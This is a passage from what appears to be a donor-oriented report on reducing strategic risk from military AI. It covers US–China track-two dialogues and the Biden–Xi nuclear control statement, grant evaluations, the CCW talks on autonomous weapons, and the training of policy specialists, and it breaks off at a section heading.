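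For the first few years the teams published nothing, which made it easier to speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI fails. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks those memos had the most impact. Competent memos showed each side that the other understood these failures, which gave each less reason to rush its own systems through testing. But the experts who wrote the memos do not decide how long armed forces test weapons, so this could help only if officials took notice.

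Jacquelyn Schneider, who also ran the crisis exercise at the CNAS workshop in 2023, designed scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons. She left the countries unnamed so that neither team had to defend its own government. In some in-person games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns choosing scenarios, and their choices showed what each side feared most.

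The teams soon found that they used the same words differently. In August 2024 they published two parallel glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, which gives American definitions, and a Chinese counterpart. Forrest has called this a common glossary, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the two sides still had no mutually agreed version more than a year later, and that the American terminology did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define. This kind of work is normally slow. The five officially recognised nuclear powers needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

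Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of creating a channel of communication and some mutual understanding. She admits that tension between the two countries limited its progress and that each new round of sanctions made talking harder.

### The September 2026 proposals

Shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings gave an American perspective and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave a Chinese one. They wrote as individuals, and neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

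Jiang and Sisson both want red lines around nuclear systems. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

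These rules would still permit a cyberattack ordered by a general, which could frighten a nuclear power just as much. In an earlier exchange, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* suggested ways to decide which AI-related crises to address first. Kahl's reply went further than these rules and included a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command at all. Kahl's proposal is simpler and covers more of the danger, but it would be no easier for an outsider to verify than Sisson's.

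Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A shared definition would fix a weakness in the presidents' promises, but the dialogue's participants have not agreed on one themselves after seven years of talks.

The third proposal, again from Jiang, is a military hotline for AI incidents. One side could use it to say that an unusual cyber operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A familiar problem is that Chinese officers may not answer for days, and automated cyber systems could exchange many attacks in that time.

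### Did dialogues produce the Biden–Xi statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Founders Pledge is proud to have funded dialogues that "preceded" this statement and the US law that followed a few weeks later. At the Brookings event, Kahl said the presidents had endorsed a principle the two teams agreed on, and Forrest gave much of the credit to the glossary.

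| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins |
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France publicly commit to human control over nuclear use |
| October 2022 | Founders Pledge launches its fund |
| April 2023 | Members of the US Congress introduce a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
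| Spring 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams want humans to make the final decision on nuclear use |
| May 2024 | A US State Department official urges China and Russia to match the Western commitment, and the official AI talks open in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The two teams publish their glossaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement |
| December 2024 | Biden signs the annual defence act |

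Founders Pledge does not name the law, but it is presumably the defence act, which includes a policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Congress spends most of a year on that act, and some members had been pressing for a similar rule since April 2023. The dialogues therefore probably had little influence on the law.

The presidents' statement is harder to explain, because it is unclear why Xi agreed to the principle two years after Washington adopted it in 2022. The dialogue may have helped, since Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* shows that the Chinese experts accepted the principle at least six months before he did. But American officials were also pressing China directly, and outside commentators wanted the same thing. Four months before the statement, for example, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) called for small steps towards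 keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. It is also possible that the Chinese experts accepted the principle because Beijing already had, since they attend such meetings only with the party's permission.

The order of events is almost no evidence that the dialogue contributed to a later US–China agreement on AI. The dialogue had been running since 2019, so it would have preceded any such agreement whether or not it helped. A donor who initially saw a 20% chance that it made a difference should keep that estimate. A Chinese government memo that borrowed the dialogue's wording would be stronger evidence. If such a memo would turn up in 30% of cases where the dialogue mattered and in 3% of cases where it did not, finding one should raise the donor's estimate to about 71%.

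Testimony from the officials who negotiated the statement would also be useful evidence, as would a change in the Chinese position soon after a particular round of the dialogue. It would also help to know what happened to the dialogue's other conclusions. By spring 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control, but the sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

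In September 2026, Jiang proposed a hotline for AI incidents, and soon afterwards the presidents agreed to set up a channel for them. The timing was probably a coincidence, because US officials had made their own proposal to China before the summit, and the governments gave the channel to economic officials, while Jiang wanted a military line. The case for his influence would be much stronger if the channel had copied an unusual detail of his plan.

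Even if the dialogue did matter, Founders Pledge deserves only part of the credit, because it gave $100,000 to a project that other donors had already supported for years. If the 11 rounds cost $100,000 to $300,000 each, the grant was 3% to 9% of the total, or somewhat more if the online rounds were cheap. Suppose that the whole dialogue had a 10% chance of making the difference, and that the grant paid for one round in 11. The grant's expected contribution was then 0.9% of a statement, at a cost of $11 million per statement. That is less than the $50 million per agreement on incidents in the earlier example, but a single sentence that nobody can verify is also worth much less.

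### A promise that cost nothing

A sceptic can argue that the statement changed nothing because neither president wanted to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. The statement also leaves out early warning and AI advice to leaders, where the danger seems greater. A president could order a launch because of an AI system's false alarm without breaking the promise. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, cited in The Straits Times, considers the statement an important point of agreement but notes signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

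Xiao replied to Sisson that the statement set a "valuable precedent" by showing that rivalry need not prevent agreement on questions that affect humanity's survival. Kahl offered his pledge on nuclear command as a supplement to the statement, and extending a promise both leaders have already made is probably easier than starting again. A promise that is easy to make can also help people inside a government. For example, an officer who objects to a plan for automated retaliation can cite the president's promise.

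This reply is convincing only if the statement leads to further steps. The 2026 promises, which extend human control beyond nuclear weapons, are some evidence that it has, though they are no easier to verify. The statement seems to have been worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that either side has accepted a real limit on its forces.

### What the recent grants cover

A donor interested in military AI has to read the grant descriptions closely. The Founders Pledge report for 2025 describes the first four grants in the table, and Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the last two.

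| Dialogue | Amount | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| INHR, between the United States, China and others | $200,000 | 2025 | Advanced AI, and AI in biology |
| Pacific Forum, between the United States, China and Russia | $250,000 | 2025 | Nuclear weapons |
| Institute for Security and Technology, planning for US–China talks | $140,000 | 2025 | Advanced AI |
| Brookings and the Hoover Institution, briefings on US–China talks | $50,000 | 2025 | Advanced AI and national security, including military AI |
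| Asilomar Dialogues, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR | $100,000 | October 2026 | Military AI and nuclear weapons |
| Discussions of space conflict with Chinese and Russian experts | $80,000 | October 2026 | Nuclear weapons and space |

Only the Brookings–Hoover grant clearly touched on military AI in 2025, and it was about 5% of the roughly $930,000 the fund spent on dialogues that year. Paying for briefings may have been a better use of $50,000 than covering half the cost of a cheap session. The Pacific Forum talks could still cover AI, since their subjects include weaknesses in nuclear command. INHR and the Institute for Security and Technology focus mostly on what very capable AI might do, regardless of who uses it.

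The Asilomar grant is the closest match for a donor worried about AI in nuclear forces. It funds annual dialogues, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, and recommendations go to UN bodies. That route may be slow, because the few governments that own nuclear weapons still have to agree to what the UN recommends.

### Influence, repetition and state control

Even a dialogue that goes well can fail if its participants have no influence. Schneider said at the Brookings event that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak for either country's military. Former officials can also lose their access after an election. Kahl's service under Biden was probably less useful once Trump returned to office. Founders Pledge says some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal, and suggests including right-leaning participants so that the work survives a change of government. Before renewing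 a grant, a donor should ask which serving officials the participants briefed after the last round, and what those officials wanted to know.

Inviting the same people repeatedly helps build trust, which takes time, and this is why Founders Pledge favours funding over several years. But after many meetings the participants will know most of each other's views, and the same few experts tend to appear in several projects. The Tsinghua team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round, which seems a sensible compromise. Founders Pledge lists how many dialogues are enough as an unanswered question.

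State control makes it hard to know what a Chinese delegate's agreement in a dialogue means. The delegate may be giving a personal opinion, testing an idea for the government or spreading false information, for example by exaggerating a weapon's abilities. Hosts can ask for evidence, question participants afterwards and compare claims across dialogues, although hosts of different dialogues currently coordinate very little.

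Centralised power can also help a dialogue influence policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Founders Pledge cites, found that Soviet centralisation sometimes made it easier for scientists with foreign contacts to change policy, because the general secretary's support could overcome opposition from the military and its suppliers. China also concentrates power in one leader, but a dialogue benefits from this only if the Chinese delegates' reports reach him or people he trusts, and foreign hosts can rarely tell whether they do.

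Hosts also take political risks. An official in the Reagan administration called Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse", and a think tank that meets Chinese experts today could attract similar suspicion. The Logan Act, a US law of 1799, criminalises some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. An administration hostile to such contacts could hinder or stop dialogues with China. Founders Pledge advises hosts to keep their own governments informed, and would prefer funding from neutral countries so that neither side suspects an influence operation. Minderoo only partly meets this standard because it is based in Australia, an American ally.

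## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Most people who campaign for a "killer robot ban" want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross has nearly the same aim. Cordula Droege, a Red Cross official, says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that she wants a treaty of "red lines that should never be crossed". Such a treaty would presumably let a navy keep a gun that shoots down missiles, with rules on where and when it may operate.

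It is less clear what such a treaty would do about an autonomous boat that attacks a warship with 300 sailors aboard. If a weapon "targets people" only when its software looks for people, the treaty would restrict the boat but not ban it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the ban to cover weapons that target people either by design or in practice, which might include the boat. This definition matters a lot for strategic risk, because a clash between the American and Chinese navies would mostly involve weapons that attack ships and aircraft, not drones that hunt individuals.

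### How campaigners expect a treaty to work

The usual plan starts with films, open letters and warnings from scientists that make the weapon look repellent. Local groups use the attention to lobby their foreign ministries. A few governments, usually ones with little use for the weapon, agree to lead. They write a strong treaty and invite other states to join, so the major military powers can't veto the text. As more states join, using the weapon becomes shameful even for those that stay out.

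The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons are the least likely to sign a treaty, so a treaty among 120 countries that have no autonomous fleets would lower strategic risk only as far as it changed the behaviour of the few governments that could fight a major war. Stigma could still affect states that don't sign. Their manufacturers would lose customers and perhaps lenders in the member states, and allies that had joined might refuse to host the weapons.

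### Landmines and cluster munitions as a test

Negotiating a weapons treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has worked before, at least partly. In 1996 CCW member states agreed to new rules on landmines that campaigners considered far too weak. Canada responded that October by inviting states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. About 50 governments had pledged to work for a ban at that point, and 122 signed in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, which led to a treaty in May 2008. Human Rights Watch (2021) recommends these processes as models for autonomous weapons because they did not require consensus.

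The United States, Russia, China and India never joined either treaty, so their behaviour is a fair test of whether stigma restrains non-members. The American record is partly encouraging. US forces used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, when sales had become politically difficult. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several wars and the work of clearance teams must explain some of the decline.

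Support for the two treaties weakened after a large war began in Europe. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty, with effect between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine declared its obligations under that treaty suspended. The five countries that left the mine treaty were only about 3% of its members, but they included every NATO country that shares a land border with Russia except Norway.

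The landmine treaty is a humanitarian success because it still has more than 160 members and protects farmers and children in dozens of countries. It should impress someone worried about great-power war much less, because the members most exposed to such a war left when they thought they might have to fight it. Most armies also found mines fairly easy to give up in 1997, whereas autonomous drones become more useful every year, so a stigma against them would have to overcome a stronger motive to use them.

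The CCW itself offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1995 its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had fielded them widely, and the United States, Russia and China eventually joined the ban. But few generals wanted such lasers, and armies had many other ways to disable a soldier.

### The talks before November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, the parties have adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. They did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions. In 2021 a majority of the parties wanted curbs on autonomous weapons for the first time, but The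 Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that the conference ended with only a vague statement. In *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States above all for blocking negotiations.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and its second a year later, by 166 to 3. The second resolution set up informal consultations but not treaty negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed negotiations. The Assembly passed a third resolution in December 2025, by 164 to 6, according to its record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

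The General Assembly is also a better forum than the CCW for addressing escalation. The CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, so its members mostly discuss the laws of war. The Assembly's 2024 resolution mentions miscalculation, arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. Human Rights Watch argues the discussions so far have overlooked such effects on international stability.

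A majority in the UN General Assembly can do little about nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so they probably objected to something else, perhaps the text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons or Assembly supervision of their command systems. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5 the same day, again with Russia and the United States against. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military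 Use of AI* calls the two resolutions pioneering, but the broader one mainly arranges more discussions.

An expert group met in Geneva under a mandate that allowed ten days of meetings a year and required consensus (United Nations, 2025). According to its chair, quoted in a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it should be binding. The group seems not to have discussed one of the campaign's main demands, a ban on anti-personnel systems. In a briefing for governments, Stop Killer Robots (2026) lists the ban among the omitted issues that later negotiations should take up.

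### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest opened in Geneva on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

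Russia held up the conference from the first morning by demanding that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, but it stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates then met informally behind closed doors for much of the week. An AFP report, reposted as HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, quotes an unnamed diplomat as saying that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

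The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Thöni explained that states would first write the instrument and then decide whether it should be a treaty, as HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports. The new expert group can recommend a binding protocol, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that this possibility was "still open", according to Anews. But the group must work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block such a recommendation.

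The table shows what the main participants wanted.

| Government or group | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control | Los Angeles Times |
| China, Iran and Ukraine | Support for a new protocol, or openness to one | Antena 3 |
| Britain, France and Germany | Start negotiating, but leave the legal status open | The Straits Times |
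| Japan, South Korea and Turkey | A non-binding agreement | Antena 3 |
| United States | Five years of talks on a non-binding agreement | The Straits Times |
| Israel | No binding rules | The Straits Times |
| Russia | No binding rules, and objections to procedure | IBTimes UK |

Reports conflict on the position of France and Germany. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of a binding law. If they proposed leaving the question open, as Reuters reported, both sides could have counted them as allies.

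Published counts of support also vary widely. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* says that about 100 wanted binding rules soon. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted only 76 that had explicitly backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. A vote in New York commits a government to very little, so the 76 are probably the best guide to how many would take part in a serious negotiation. Canada began the landmine treaty process in 1996 with fewer states than that.

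Even a binding agreement might change less than campaigners hope. A draft AFP saw during the conference described a "framework protocol" that would essentially restate how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules possible later. The United States, which already says existing law is sufficient, would find such a protocol easier to accept because it would hardly limit what American forces can do.

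### Voluntary alternatives

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which seek political promises from governments and cover much more than weapons. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, 60 countries signed a non-binding statement, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not sign, and Russia was not invited. Experts criticised the statement for leaving out AI-guided drones and the risk of escalation, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

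The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 governments there signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Strained relations between the United States and its allies may explain some of the drop, but it is still a poor result for a process whose main attraction was that joining required almost nothing of states.

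The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 governments endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing governments promise to test systems for clearly defined uses, train operators to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises do more to address the possible causes of an accidental war than a ban on anti-personnel weapons would. But nobody checks whether governments keep them, and the final version dropped an earlier passage on human control of nuclear decisions. The current US administration voted against the UN resolution on military AI and did not sign in Spain, so it may not put much effort into a declaration it inherited.

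### The case for giving elsewhere first

The states that matter most for strategic risk refuse binding limits, and campaigns have little influence over them. Street protests in Vienna will not persuade the Russian government, and forecasters think the United States is very unlikely to sign a treaty. China is more open, but its support for a ban may do little to constrain it. Its 2018 paper for the CCW described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be switched off and kill indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban based on that description and still build nearly everything it plans to.

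Compliance would be harder to check than it was with mines. A clearance team that digs up an anti-personnel mine has proof that somebody laid it, and markings on the mine often show who made it. Drone wreckage usually does not show whether a person or a program chose the target. Investigators would need the drone's internal records, most of which the attacker holds. States could agree to keep these records and show them to a panel after a disputed attack, but a government accused of an unlawful strike would have strong reasons to say the records were lost.

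Even a treaty that worked perfectly would do almost nothing about AI's effects on nuclear stability. A treaty with a weak definition of human control could also shift the danger to weapons that are only nominally supervised, if armies complied by having officers approve targets without really checking them.

A treaty could make war more likely if members gave up useful weapons and a hostile neighbour did not. This is roughly the reason the Baltic states gave for leaving the mine treaty. The objection is serious for a ban that covers anti-ship and air-defence systems, which protect weaker states from attack, but much less so for a ban on machines that target individual people.

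### The Future of Life Institute's reply

The Future of Life Institute, especially Anthony Aguirre, has made the strongest reply. Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons raise the risk of war between major powers, that they could become weapons of mass destruction, and that governing them is practice for governing more capable AI.

Even if Aguirre is right about war, a ban on weapons that target people would only slightly address his concerns, which are speed, miscalculation and fighting becoming politically easier. His argument supports a different treaty, such as one that limits autonomous craft near a rival's forces, or one that requires them to stop after one exchange of fire until a person decides what to do.

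The argument about mass destruction fits the campaign's demands much better. Most of today's drones need pilots, which limits how many people a small force can kill at once. In a hypothetical case where each attack takes a pilot half an hour and one attack in three kills somebody, killing a million people within a day would take 125,000 pilots working 12 hours each. Software that finds and attacks people by itself would remove the need for pilots, and the attacker would need only three million drones and a way to launch them. The production limits behind Maas and colleagues' doubts about swarms look weaker now that Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024. However, most of these have short ranges, and an attacker would still have to get them near a city.

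States with nuclear weapons can already kill a million people in a day, so the new danger comes from other governments and armed groups. A treaty wouldn't bind armed groups, but it could require member states to stop their companies from making and exporting software for hunting people, much as chemical weapons law controls certain ingredients. Copying software is far easier than making nerve gas, but keeping these weapons from other governments and armed groups is still the best strategic argument for the ban. The ban is also urgent if Anna Hehir, who leads the institute's work on military AI, is right that Ukraine has seen early use of fully autonomous systems. She relies on media reports, and experts cited by the German news agency DPA say there is no evidence yet that such weapons are in use.

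The argument about practice is harder to assess. Diplomats who have learned to define human control could use that knowledge in talks about more capable AI, and a success might make the next agreement seem achievable. But diplomats also learn from failures. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, complained in November that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year", which is a poor model for a faster-moving technology. The United States and China set up their 2026 channel on AI incidents without any treaty on weapons. If practice is the main aim, diplomats would probably learn more from a confidence-building measure between those two countries, because both would have to carry it out.

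### What a grant could change before 2028

An extra $250,000 would raise Stop Killer Robots' budget by nearly a fifth, but the campaign would still face the same vetoes within the CCW. The two-year mandate ends at about the time of the US presidential election in November 2028, so the present administration will decide the American position throughout. If the new expert group also meets for ten days a year, it will have only about 20 days to write an instrument. A donor who funds more general lobbying in Geneva is relying mostly on Russia changing its position.

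Improving the text could achieve more. A lawyer and a retired naval officer could draft clauses on escalation, such as a time limit on autonomous operation or a duty to report a malfunction quickly to the other side, and brief friendly delegations on them. Brazil or Austria could then propose them. The clauses might remain in a non-binding instrument and serve as a starting point for talks between rivals. Campaigners may be reluctant to help if they fear extra issues will delay the ban, so a think tank might be a better recipient of the grant.

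Some governments could also change their position even if Russia and the United States do not. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all develop AI-based weapons and have not committed to binding rules. A treaty that included several of them would put more pressure on manufacturers than one limited to states without arms industries. Giving $40,000 to a capable group in each country would cost $240,000 and might do more than another round of the campaign's much smaller grants.

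The most ambitious option is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this, and Stop Killer Robots already considers the choice of forum less important than getting started. Campaigners made the same proposal after earlier failures in Geneva, as Fortune (2021) and Common Dreams (2022) reported. In 2024 Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons with more than 140 states, but no government has launched such a process the way Canada did in 1996. The obstacle seems to be that no government is willing to annoy its allies, rather than a lack of reports explaining how to do it.

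Many governments will probably not leave the CCW while its mandate is still running, since opponents can say that the official talks deserve a chance. An outside process is therefore more likely to begin after November 2028 than before. Donors could pay for preparation now, including a draft text and travel for officials from poorer countries, so that a host could start quickly if the CCW fails. Because this money would be wasted if no host appeared, donors could reasonably require the campaign to name a government that has privately agreed to consider the role, and then confirm this with that government's diplomats.

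A rough comparison suggests that funding an outside treaty would avert fewer deaths per dollar than funding an agreement on AI incidents. In the earlier calculation, a $250,000 grant towards the incident agreement averted 50 of the 100,000 deaths expected per decade from wars that begin through an AI incident, at $5,000 each. The same sum might raise the chance of an outside treaty by one percentage point, twice as much as it raised the chance of the incident agreement. If the treaty, without the main military powers, averted only 1% of those wars, the grant would avert ten expected deaths at $25,000 each.

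Suppose also that autonomous weapons would cause 10,000 more civilian deaths a year than other weapons would, for a decade, and that the treaty prevents 5% of these deaths. That adds 50 expected deaths averted, and the overall price falls to about $4,200. All these figures are invented, and the 10,000 could easily be far too high, because armies without autonomous drones may kill the same people with piloted ones. On figures like these, most of the treaty's benefit is humanitarian. A donor who values that benefit could reasonably put the campaign first, but one who gives only to prevent a great-power war would do better to look for projects on escalation clauses, or give to something else.

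## Training and placing specialists

Training programmes try to produce specialists who understand both AI and how militaries would use it. An AI engineer may know that a language model gives different answers to the same question, but not which officer would consult it in a nuclear crisis. A retired arms negotiator usually knows the military side but lacks the technical knowledge. The programmes also try to place people in jobs that require both, such as drafting rules for uncrewed boats or advising a legislator on AI in early warning.

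### How large is the shortage?

Most of the evidence for a shortage of specialists comes from organisations that pay for training. Ruhl's 2022 report for Founders Pledge mentions a "talent shortage" among people who study strategic risk. A Carnegie Corporation of New York grant description, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, states that most nuclear experts in universities and non-profits lack the technical fluency to assess how AI will affect deterrence. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by a count.

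Nobody seems to publish data on vacancies, ages or pay for specialists in AI and nuclear policy. Existing workforce studies mostly cover other groups. The American Nuclear Society's *Highlights from the 2025 ANS State of the Nuclear Workforce survey* covers the nuclear industry, and *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) uses interviews and roundtables to study the US nuclear security workforce.

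The same names keep appearing across projects. Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both the CNAS workshop and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Michael Horowitz worked on both the automation-bias experiments and Perry World House's nuclear project. This could be an indirect sign that few others can do the work, or it could just mean that organisers invite people they have heard of.

The usual routes into nuclear policy also take few people. Scoville Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists six people for all of 2025, placed with groups such as the Arms Control Association. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* (2026) announces a cohort of eight. By comparison, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists across the US government, had 281 fellows in 2024–25, according to its *Program History*.

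### Losses at the State Department

The US government has meanwhile dismissed some of its specialists. In July 2025 the State Department cut about 1,350 posts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). The Guardian's *‘It’s a madhouse’* (2025) reports that about 3,000 people left in total, including those who took buyouts. The department had also announced that it would merge its arms control and nonproliferation offices, according to Kimball's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (2025).

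Most of these people did not work on weapons, but the cuts reached several offices that matter for military AI. The cyber bureau lost staff who handled relations with other governments. The department also fired its top experts on the South China Sea, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025). Mark Goodman, who retired in February 2025 after 30 years in nuclear policy, writes in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the cuts eliminated the office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy. An anonymous weapons adviser told The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that one office dealing with weapons of mass destruction had lost nearly all its working-level posts, while equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody.

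These accounts come from people who lost their jobs or opposed the cuts, and none includes the number of arms-control experts who left. Members of Congress asked for such details in a September 2025 letter released by Representative John Garamendi's office. They also asked who would represent the United States at the CCW.

The cuts put experienced people on the job market, as the MacArthur Foundation's exit did. But they also removed officials who might have used outside research and eliminated jobs that trainees might have taken. A fellow on a one-year placement is a poor substitute for an official who has known the Chinese negotiators for 20 years.

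### What a specialist costs

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places technology experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. According to Grantable's funding listing *Horizon Fellowship*, junior fellows receive $75,000 a year and senior fellows $113,000, plus $15,000 towards health costs. A senior fellow therefore costs at least $128,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so Horizon mainly attracts people willing to take a large pay cut.

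The full cost is higher because Horizon also recruits and trains its fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 2022 to 2024. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is adding 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Dividing the grants by the first 80 fellows gives about $376,000 each, which is probably too high because some of the money will have paid for other programmes and later cohorts.

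Horizon works mainly on AI and biotechnology, and doesn't say how many fellows deal with military uses. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, among Horizon's past hosts. Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, $150,000 for a government placement on AI and biosecurity. That placement didn't directly address military AI, but a similar one in an office that deals with autonomous weapons would probably cost about as much.

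Fellows can start within months, although security clearances may delay them. All Native Managed Services' *USAID STPF Final Report*, on AAAS fellows at the US foreign aid agency, says that some received a "secret" clearance only in the days before the contract ended in January 2022, five months into the fellowship year. Nuclear posts often need a higher clearance.

Academic training is slower. A doctorate usually takes at least five years, and a two-year postdoctoral post costs about $138,000 at the salary and overhead rates in the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' sample budget. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes $300,000 for Dartmouth College to train young scholars to model the effects of nuclear weapons. Academic training is a reasonable investment in someone who might lead a research team in the 2030s, but it will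 not help with the US–China incident channel.

### Retraining people who already have the jobs

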